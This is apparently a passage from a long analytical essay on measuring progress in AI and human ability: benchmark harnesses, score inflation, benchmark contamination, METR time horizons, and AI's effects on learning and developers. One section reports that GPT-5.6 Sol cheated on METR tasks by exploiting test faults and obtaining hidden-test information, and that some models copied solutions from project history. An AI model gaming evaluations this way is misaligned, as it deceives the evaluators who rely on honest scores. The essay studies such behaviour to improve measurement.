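The two widely quoted scores differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. When both runs used maximum effort, the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. At low effort, it raised the score by 80 points.

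The Standard harness handicaps a model that relies on its earlier reasoning. OpenAI noticed this when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

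OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores. But ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that these features make a large difference, and other companies' models can also benefit from a better harness. With one built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

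A trend line that mixes harnesses can mislead badly. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, an apparent gain of 92 points. With both models on the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, which is still large. The other 37 points came from Astra's change of harness and effort setting. As with the SAT, the split depends on what the analyst holds constant. If both models had used the adapter, the share due to the new model would probably have been different.

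### How the inference budget moves a score

The inference budget is the amount of computation a system may use during a test. It resembles a time limit for people. A larger budget lets a model reason longer before answering, correct its mistakes or try several approaches.

Repeated attempts show how large the effect can be. If a system solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and it can recognise a correct solution, its chance of success in k independent attempts is

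P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 67% for five independent attempts and 89% for ten. In practice, the gain is smaller, because a model that misinterprets a task tends to repeat the mistake. On tasks without a reliable check, the system may also pick the wrong attempt. Extra attempts therefore help most with problems such as repairing software, where the system can run tests on its work.

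Longer reasoning usually brings diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same models at several reasoning levels and notes that performance typically levels off. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 21 points from low to medium effort, 16 from medium to high, 5 from high to xhigh and 3 from xhigh to max. The run without reasoning was an exception, scoring twice as high as the low-effort run.

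Reasoning effort made no apparent difference in the Provider Adapter harness because all six runs scored near the ceiling, between 96.7% and 99.9%. Harder games might well have separated the runs.

A larger budget for each step doesn't always make the whole test more expensive. In the Standard harness, maximum effort was the cheapest setting, presumably because a model that has understood a game wastes fewer moves, so a forecaster who wants to compare models at equal cost can't rely on the name of the effort setting. The setting also affects trends. If testers had run Astra at medium effort one year and maximum effort the next, its score in the Standard harness would have risen by 24 points without any change in the model.

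### Which conditions to hold constant

ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

Like a fixed vocabulary test, a fixed harness can become outdated over many years, even though it keeps the conditions nominally equal. A harness that discards private reasoning slightly lowers the scores of a model that barely uses any, but greatly lowers the scores of one that depends on it. The trend would then understate progress. If testers always use the best available harness instead, the trend combines progress in models with progress in tooling. That may suit a forecaster of practical capability, but not someone asking how fast the models themselves are improving.

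The remedy is the gold bridge study that Andrew Ho recommends for school tests. Testers would run the old and new models in each of the old and new harnesses, at a fixed budget. From the four scores, they could tell how much of the gain comes from the model, how much comes from the harness, and whether new models gain more from a good harness than old ones do.

Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had more reason to try than a student taking PISA. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. These claims can both be true because the score rewards efficiency and the average tester does worse than the best testers.

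In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also ran it in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs. For one maze game, it built separate tools for navigation, combat and moving guards. The testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

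### Should tests of people allow AI?

People's tools are changing as well. Their assisted ability is what they can do with AI, and their unassisted ability is what they can do without it. A trend in one may be weak evidence about the other.

When people take a test with help from a strong enough AI system, their scores mostly measure the AI's ability. Suppose two students solve 40% and 80% of the questions on their own, and an AI system solves 90%. If the students can recognise a correct answer and the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, they will score 94% and 98% with its help, so the gap between them will shrink from 40 points to 4. With a newer AI system that solves 95%, they will score 97% and 99%, and their average will rise by 2 points even if neither has learned anything.

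Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, measured both abilities in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four mathematics sessions, students first practised with their textbook and notes, with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version set up as a tutor, depending on the condition to which the researchers had randomly assigned their class. The tutor gave hints that teachers had helped to write and avoided giving away the answer. All students then took an exam without a laptop or notes.

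During practice, students with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. The tutor therefore more than doubled scores during practice without clearly changing what students could do alone.

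Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the lower exam scores. Students probably learned less from the practice because they copied answers; the experiment does not show that they lost skills they already had. Because it covered only one school and a few sessions, with an exam soon after each practice, it can't show what years of use would do or whether students would learn to use the chatbot more sensibly. The 2023 model also often gave wrong answers, which may have hurt learning in a way that a newer model would not.

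Hannon's Wall Street Journal report, *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says*, describes a similar pattern among 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a single Chinese county. AI use raised their homework grades, but their results in later closed-book exams declined sharply.

### Doctors after exposure to AI

Losing an existing skill differs from failing to learn a new one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

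The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Other changes could explain it, though, because the study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres also became much busier, with examinations, including those using AI, rising from 795 to 1,382, and doctors in a hurry may miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly below the rate without AI in the earlier period. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the workload may have lowered detection in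 general. Deskilling within three months is plausible, and worrying if true, but this study can't establish it.

### The 20-point gap in PISA

PISA's figures on AI are easy to misread. According to the OECD, students who use AI for schoolwork tasks such as summarising or drafting score about 20 points lower in science than students who do not use it. But students who use AI every week for general purposes score about the same as non-users.

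The 20-point gap is a correlation. Students who struggle with science may be more likely to ask AI for help, in which case the low scores came first. Students who use AI for drafting may also differ in motivation or in the schools they attend. The OECD calls the relationship complex, which is more cautious than the headline of Hannon's report.

The trend in science also makes it hard to treat the whole gap as an effect of AI. In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. If all of them lost 20 points as a result, the average would be about 9 points lower than without AI. But science scores have not changed significantly since 2022, when hardly any students had used a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that AI causes less than the full gap, or that fewer students use it in the harmful way, although something else could have raised scores by a similar amount.

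### Tracking both abilities

Whether to track people's ability with or without tools depends on the forecast. Ability with tools matters more for predicting what people will produce at work, although a higher test score does not necessarily mean they will produce more. Ability without tools matters when the tool is unavailable and when people have to judge whether its answer is right. It probably also affects how well they learn new things.

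PISA's new assessment of computational problem solving lets students consult tutorials and examples and receive feedback while they work. Scores on this test correlate at 0.76 with science scores, compared with 0.88 between science and mathematics. Part of the difference may come from how well students use the help, but the test also has different content, so the correlations alone can't isolate that skill.

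Testers could make a clearer comparison by randomly assigning people to answer the same questions with or without AI. Because the AI would improve between rounds, they should also keep an old model and give it to a third group each time. If scores with the old model stayed level while scores with the newest one rose, the gain would come from the AI rather than from people getting better at using it.

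## What happens when a measure becomes a target

Unlike PISA results, some scores determine whether a teacher gets a bonus or which AI model a customer buys. This gives people a reason to raise the scores by any means available, so the scores can rise for years without much change in the ability they are meant to measure.

### Goodhart, Campbell and three ways to raise a score

Economists had found stable relationships between the money supply and other economic quantities, but these broke down when the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist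 Marilyn Strathern (1997).

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. He thought school tests, for example, could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the scores became the goal of teaching.

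Neither law specifies how large the distortion will be or how soon it will appear. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise by more than the ability they are meant to measure. The pressure breaks measurement invariance, because a coached pupil now scores higher than an equally able, uncoached pupil did before.

People can inflate a score by learning the specific items, by shifting effort from untested to tested skills, or by manipulating the scoring. Suppose a mathematics course has ten topics, the yearly test has 40 questions on six of them, and pupils can solve half the questions on any topic. The score could rise from 50% to 60% in any of these ways:

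| What happened | Yearly test | New questions, same six topics | New questions, all ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils practised 10 repeated questions and now solve 90% of them | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Teachers moved lessons to the tested topics, so pupils solve 60% there and 35% elsewhere | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Staff corrected four wrong answers on every sheet | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Only the shift in teaching leaves a substantial real gain. Pupils get better at six topics, though in this example they lose as much on the other four. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how much the untested topics matter. Learning specific items can leave a small real gain, since a pupil who memorises the answers to a vocabulary test does know those words. Correcting the answer sheets leaves no real gain. Pressure can also make teachers work harder and teach every topic better, so a rise in scores under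 pressure isn't necessarily inflated.

### Audit tests in American schools

Researchers estimate score inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has been coached for. If pupils have really improved, their scores should rise on both tests.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, studied a large American school district that had switched from one commercial test to another. Third-graders' average mathematics score dropped by about half a school year in the first year of the new test, but was back at its old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of classes. These pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when it was the official test.

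That last step makes the study convincing. Pupils did worse on the old test than before, which suggests that much of each rise came from growing familiarity with whichever test was in use. If the initial drop had meant only that the new test was harder or had stricter norms, the later recovery would have been a real improvement, and pupils should have done better on the old test. Someone who extended the four years of rising scores would have predicted steady progress, even though the district was roughly back where it started.

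Kentucky paid cash rewards to schools whose scores on the state test improved. In *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) compared gains on that test with gains on NAEP, which schools have little reason to coach for because it doesn't report results for individual schools. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about 0.76 standard deviations in two years, while NAEP scores did not rise. In mathematics, between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and 0.17 on NAEP, and eighth-grade scores rose by 0.52 on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Taken at face value, about a quarter of the mathematics gain carried over to NAEP.

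Score inflation can also differ between groups. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking quickly on the Texas state test but growing slightly on NAEP.

The main weakness of an audit is that the two tests may cover different content. If Kentucky's schools had improved at topics that NAEP barely tests, a real gain would look like inflation, as in the second row of the table. Overlap between the tests hides some inflation, because some of the coaching for one also raises scores on the other. The two trends could also separate without any coaching if pupils tried harder each year on the state test, but not on NAEP, as they came to understand the stakes.

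Differences in content between the two tests probably don't explain most of the gap in Kentucky, because the state had partly modelled its test on NAEP. Koretz and Barron also found that pupils tended to do better on reused questions than on new ones within the state's own mathematics test, as one would expect if teachers were preparing them for specific questions.

The records behind the Flynn effect are much less exposed to this problem. Nobody rewards people in a norming sample for a high IQ, and conscripts who wanted to avoid the army had a reason to score low.

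### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

AI developers have more opportunity than schools to inflate a score, even by accident. They train models on vast amounts of public text and code, which may include a benchmark's problems and solutions, an overlap researchers call contamination.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code before it was fixed. It has to write its own fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI put the collection together in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

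OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes why the company gave up on the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

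The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose to audit problems that models had failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests. If those 82 problems were impossible to pass without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown may have come largely from flaws in the benchmark.

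Contamination can get a model past such a limit, because one that has memorized the original repair may also have learned the unstated details. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning referred to an option that the software's developers added in a later version, and the hidden tests required that option.

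OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some original repairs or problem descriptions word for word. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, but a separate check of the strongest cases looked for this. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

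OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same publication, though it had found some milder contamination there too. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

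A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks passed, but by these counts only 482 to 531 tasks were sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and at least 105 if the engineers were right. These passes don't prove contamination, because some broken tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

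Broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. Even if models had gone from failing all 249 to passing them all, that would add 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 would have to come from sound tasks, where contamination or copying could also have helped. So coding ability probably did improve, but the 57-point rise is a poor measure of how much.

### Training on what is easy to check

Developers also shift effort towards tested skills, much as teachers do. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics. Most benchmarks also rely on answers that a computer can check,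 so they cover the skills that are easiest to train.

These gains are real in the same sense as those of the pupils who got better at six topics, but a forecaster would be wrong to assume that they extend equally to everything else. In METR's November 2026 update, for example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, a single comparison can't show whether the models lacked training or the task is harder for such systems.

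### One model with three time horizons

A system can also manipulate the scoring during the test. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some cases, it obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

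The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure is too strict if Sol could have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this strong.

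The choice of scoring rule can change the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours. That is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't then use METR's judgement as independent evidence that the trend continued.

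Changes in how often models cheat can also alter a trend, even if the scoring rule stays the same. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Suppose this process catches 90% of cheating. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and a later one in 30%, undetected cheating rises from 0.1% to 3% of runs, while detected cheating rises from 0.9% to 27%. METR's standard rule counts detected cheating as failure, so the later model's time horizon could be too low even though more cheating went undetected. METR adds that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a new prompt could also change the trend.

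### What the remedies cost a long series

Keeping test items private protects against models learning them in advance. It also disrupts a series less than other remedies, because the same items can stay in use. When METR runs its private tasks on open models, it requires the companies hosting them to retain no data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits that this is expensive. However, outsiders can't check private items for flaws. Privacy also doesn't prevent a shift in training effort, and Sol didn't need to have seen METR's tasks beforehand to exploit their scoring.

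Regularly changing a test's questions makes the test harder to learn. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, alongside private test sets under strict access controls. This may work well for ranking current models, but a long series would need twelve links a year, because, as Costa stresses, refreshed benchmarks still need explicit linking. Even a single change can disrupt a series. After enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, METR (2026) attributed the changes in models' time horizons mainly to the altered tasks and random noise.

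The danger is a small error that always goes in the same direction, as with successive editions of an IQ test. If every monthly link on Epoch's original scale were 0.02 units too high, a real gain of 0.55 units a year would appear as 0.79, about 44% too high.

School tests repeat some questions, called anchor items, to link scores from two years, but teachers can learn to expect those questions. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by running old models on the new test and using their scores as the link, since a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the new questions can't have learned them. The old models' scores on the earlier test must also be free of contamination.

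Audit tests estimate how much of the rise in the main series to believe, without changing that series. For a coding benchmark, evaluators could write fresh problems of the same type and difficulty, then give both sets to an older and a newer model. If the newer model leads by 20 points on the public problems but by only 8 on the fresh ones, about 12 points of its lead are suspect. This audit would not detect a shift of effort towards coding, because the fresh problems cover the same skills. Detecting that shift would require a broader test. An audit also stops working once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

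For a long series, the best compromise is probably to keep a fixed core of private test items and add a small, fresh audit every year or two. Evaluators would still have to inspect individual runs for cheating, and they should publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did for Sol.

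## What a point on the scale is worth outside the test

An audit test can confirm that pupils have become better at mathematics, but not that they will make better engineers. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as a supervisor's rating of job performance. Psychologists call this outcome the criterion.

Researchers usually estimate criterion validity from people tested at about the same time. If IQ correlates at 0.5 with job performance, people who score one standard deviation above average will perform, on average, half a standard deviation above average. Such a correlation is evidence that people with higher scores do better than their contemporaries, but not that a generation with higher scores does better than the one before.

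A simple equation for each generation shows why:

expected performance = a + b × score

Here b is the gain in performance that goes with each extra point among people tested in the same year, and a sets the general level. Suppose performance is measured on an IQ-like scale, and b is 0.5 in both 1950 and 1980. If everyone's score rises by 20 points between those years because the puzzles have become familiar, and nobody performs any differently outside the test, a falls by 10. Psychologists would find the test equally valid in both years, but they would be wrong to predict from the higher scores that people in 1980 perform 10 points better.

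In his lecture, Flynn describes a young man with an IQ of 75 whom Arthur Jensen had interviewed. The man often went to baseball games but was vague about the rules and didn't know how many players were on a team. Extending the American IQ gains back to 1900 gives schoolchildren of that year an average just under 70 on present norms. If such a score meant then what it means now, about half of all Americans would have been unable to follow baseball. Flynn's father, who was born in 1885, taught him to keep score and talked as if practically everyone could. These are anecdotes, but it is hard to believe that half of Americans couldn't follow the game.

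### Flynn's argument from the Dutch gains

In 1987, Flynn used the large Dutch gains to argue that rising IQ scores could not be a rise in intelligence of the same size. His argument has four premises:

1. Dutch men tested in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than the previous generation.
2. If this was a gain in intelligence, it raised the whole distribution, including the top.
3. Exceptional achievement depends on a high level of intelligence, so many more people should have become capable of it.
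4. Such a large increase in exceptional talent would be visible.

Flynn saw no such increase, so he concluded that at least most of the gain was something other than intelligence.

The argument gets its force from the normal curve. If the average rises from 100 to 120 and the standard deviation stays at 15, the share of people above a high threshold grows enormously:

| IQ on the old norms | Share above it before | Share above it after | Increase |
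|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 25% | 11-fold |
| 140 | 0.38% | 9.1% | 24-fold |
| 150 | 0.043% | 2.3% | 53-fold |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.38% | 121-fold |

Of every 100,000 men, 43 would have scored above 150 in the earlier generation and about 2,300 in the later one.

The first premise is correct about test scores. But the Dutch conscripts gained their 20 points on matrix puzzles, on which gains have been unusually large, so their other abilities may not have improved as much.

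The second premise is weaker, because the share of very high scorers depends heavily on the spread. If the standard deviation had shrunk from 15 to 12 as the average rose, the number of people scoring above 150 would have grown 14-fold instead of 53-fold. With a standard deviation of 10, it would only have tripled. The spread can shrink as the average rises when low scorers gain the most, as they did among German speakers tested between 2005 and 2024.

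Great discoveries also take persistence, training and luck, but this weakens the third premise mainly when something they require is in limited supply. If one person in a hundred has the necessary persistence, whatever their IQ, a 53-fold increase in people with IQs above 150 still means a 53-fold increase in people who have both the IQ and the persistence. By contrast, a country with a fixed number of laboratories and professorships can't employ 53 times as many scientists, however many it could train.

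One objection to the fourth premise was that Flynn published his argument too early to judge it. The Dutch gains had accelerated from decade to decade, so the highest-scoring men were the most recent conscripts. Those who were about 18 in 1982 were only about 23 when he published, and had hardly begun their careers. The objection is weaker now, because those men are in their early sixties and a 53-fold increase in Dutch genius would have been hard to miss.

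The argument therefore works well against the claim that the two generations differed as much as contemporaries whose IQs are 20 points apart, but it can't rule out a smaller gain. A real rise of 3 points would have doubled the number of people with IQs above 150, and nobody could have distinguished that increase from the effects of growing universities and research budgets.

### Flynn's later answer

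Flynn later called it "the wrong question" to ask whether IQ gains are intelligence gains, because it suggests that people must have improved at everything or at nothing. He preferred to compare each subtest with the skills outside the test that most resemble it.

Flynn compared American subtest gains with NAEP results. Between 1971 and 2002, the reading scores of younger pupils rose by the equivalent of 3.9 IQ points, but those of 12th graders hardly rose. In mathematics, younger pupils gained almost 7 points between 1973 and 2000, and 12th graders gained nothing. Flynn argued that children were learning the mechanics of reading and calculation earlier, but that adult books also require vocabulary and general knowledge, and algebra requires mathematical reasoning. Scores on the Wechsler subtests closest to those skills had barely improved.

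The same approach can be applied to British data. Children's understanding of volume and heaviness fell by 0.8 standard deviations between 1975 and 2003, and their Wechsler arithmetic scores fell by 0.4 between 1990 and 2003. Both declines come to about 0.03 standard deviations a year, in a period when many people would have expected intelligence to rise.

This is more useful to a forecaster than a verdict on "intelligence", but the evidence has limits. Flynn chose his explanations after seeing the trends, and most of his outside criteria are themselves tests. The 12th-grade results could also reflect a change in who was tested, if more struggling pupils stayed in school. Flynn suggests that the large gains on Similarities help people in managerial and technical jobs, who must often make decisions without set rules. That is plausible, but he doesn't measure how well people did those jobs.

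Flynn also explains how people could do badly on a test while coping well in life. In one study he cites, 20 of the harder items in Raven's matrices required formal reasoning, in which people work with relations between abstract rules. Someone who reasoned only about concrete things could solve at most about 40 of the 60 items. Soldiers and mechanics of the 1910s could have been ingenious in familiar situations and still have hit that limit.

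### A natural unit for AI

A benchmark score of 60% is no easier to interpret in terms of practical work than an IQ of 110. METR's time horizon is an attempt to solve this by borrowing a unit from outside the test, the working time of a skilled person. METR's original method fits this formula to each AI system's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the system solves a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and log without a subscript is the natural logarithm. A higher α means a more capable system, and β describes how much its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

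Suppose a system solves 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and a third of tasks that take 4 hours. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:2, a factor of 8, as task length doubles four times. That gives a β of 0.52 and, with t in minutes, an α of 3.42. The 50% time horizon is about 95 minutes. With results from hundreds of tasks, an analyst uses logistic regression to find the values of α and β that fit best.

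The 80% time horizon of the same system is 15 minutes. This shorter figure is more useful to someone who needs dependable results, though even an 80% success rate is too low for much real work.

AI systems tend to reliably succeed at some tasks of a given length and reliably fail at others, so a 50% time horizon does not mean that a system fails at random half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks. When a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If attempts had been independent, given the fitted chances of success, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

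The human times also have weaknesses. METR hired software engineers, typically for about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of very long ones. If two engineers finish in 2 and 4.5 hours and two others give up after 8, the recorded time is 3 hours. Leaving out failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer.

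METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of the tasks (about 66), for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's time estimate instead. If experts consistently gave times twice as long as the true ones, a system's time horizon could be up to twice as long as it should be, depending on how much those tasks influenced the fit.

### A tenfold increase can be a small step

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

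log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. All systems share the same curve, which can bend but never fall. The estimated curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes.

A time horizon can therefore rise tenfold, from 3 to 30 minutes, with only a small improvement in the system. Suppose a system solves 50% of 3-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute ones. It has to gain 5 percentage points on the longer tasks to reach a time horizon of 30 minutes. The next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, looks equally large on a chart of time horizons but is much harder. With the β of 0.52 from the earlier example, a system with a time horizon of 30 minutes solves only 15% of 5-hour tasks and has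 to raise that to 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on held-out groups of related tasks. Its estimates were more accurate than a straight-line model's on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two models gave almost the same results. The curve therefore changes how we interpret past progress more than it changes the estimates for recent models.

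When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the capability values (α) from their own model to match METR's time horizons, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track AI systems' ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a valid time horizon, but they assume three of them, including that METR's tasks represent real work. They test only whether the time a task takes people predicts how difficult it is for AI, and whether it does so equally for tasks of all lengths. Human time is a good predictor for METR's software tasks, but they cite other researchers who found it a poor one for understanding videos and for a broad range of paid work. A system with a 5-hour time horizon in software may therefore be unable to do 5-hour tasks in other jobs.

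### Do developers finish sooner?

A system with a 1-hour time horizon doesn't necessarily save anyone an hour. Suppose a developer gives it a task, spends c minutes on instructions and checking, and does the task alone if the system fails. On average, this takes

c + (1 − p) × t

minutes. For a 60-minute task with a 50% chance of success and 20 minutes of checking, the result is 50 minutes, a saving of 10. If checking takes 35 minutes, the developer needs 65 minutes and would have been faster alone. Someone who knows the project well might need only 20 minutes without AI for a task that takes an outsider an hour. With 20 minutes of checking, AI raises that to 30.

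METR tested the effect of AI on experienced programmers in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers of large open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own work, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). At the time, AI systems could already solve many benchmark programming problems. The trial is strong evidence that this ability did not translate into faster work for these developers, who knew their projects unusually well.

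The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both intervals include no effect.

METR believes that the true benefit was larger than the trial measured, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 without it. If AI saves 5% of the time on each of eight tasks and 90% on each of two others, the average saving is 22%, but a trial that leaves out those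 two would measure only 5%.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse. The recorded times were also less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR's February 2026 progress report nevertheless says that recent models materially speed up work. That may well be true, but the conclusion relies on METR's interviews and its reasoning about selection as much as on the measured times.

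Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Value differs from speed, since AI may let people take on better projects. But March 2025 falls within the months when METR measured a slowdown among the developers it studied. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

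### From code to software that people use

A developer can finish every task faster without delivering much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They estimated how output changed after developers adopted three generations of AI tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

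The increase shrank at each stage between writing code and delivering a product. With all three generations combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions meant for users).

The study is observational, and developers may adopt a new tool just when they are starting an ambitious project. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who secretly use AI too, though anything else that changed during the year could affect the result. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Counts are also hard to interpret, because a release can contain one small correction or a year's work.

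Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, this corresponds to

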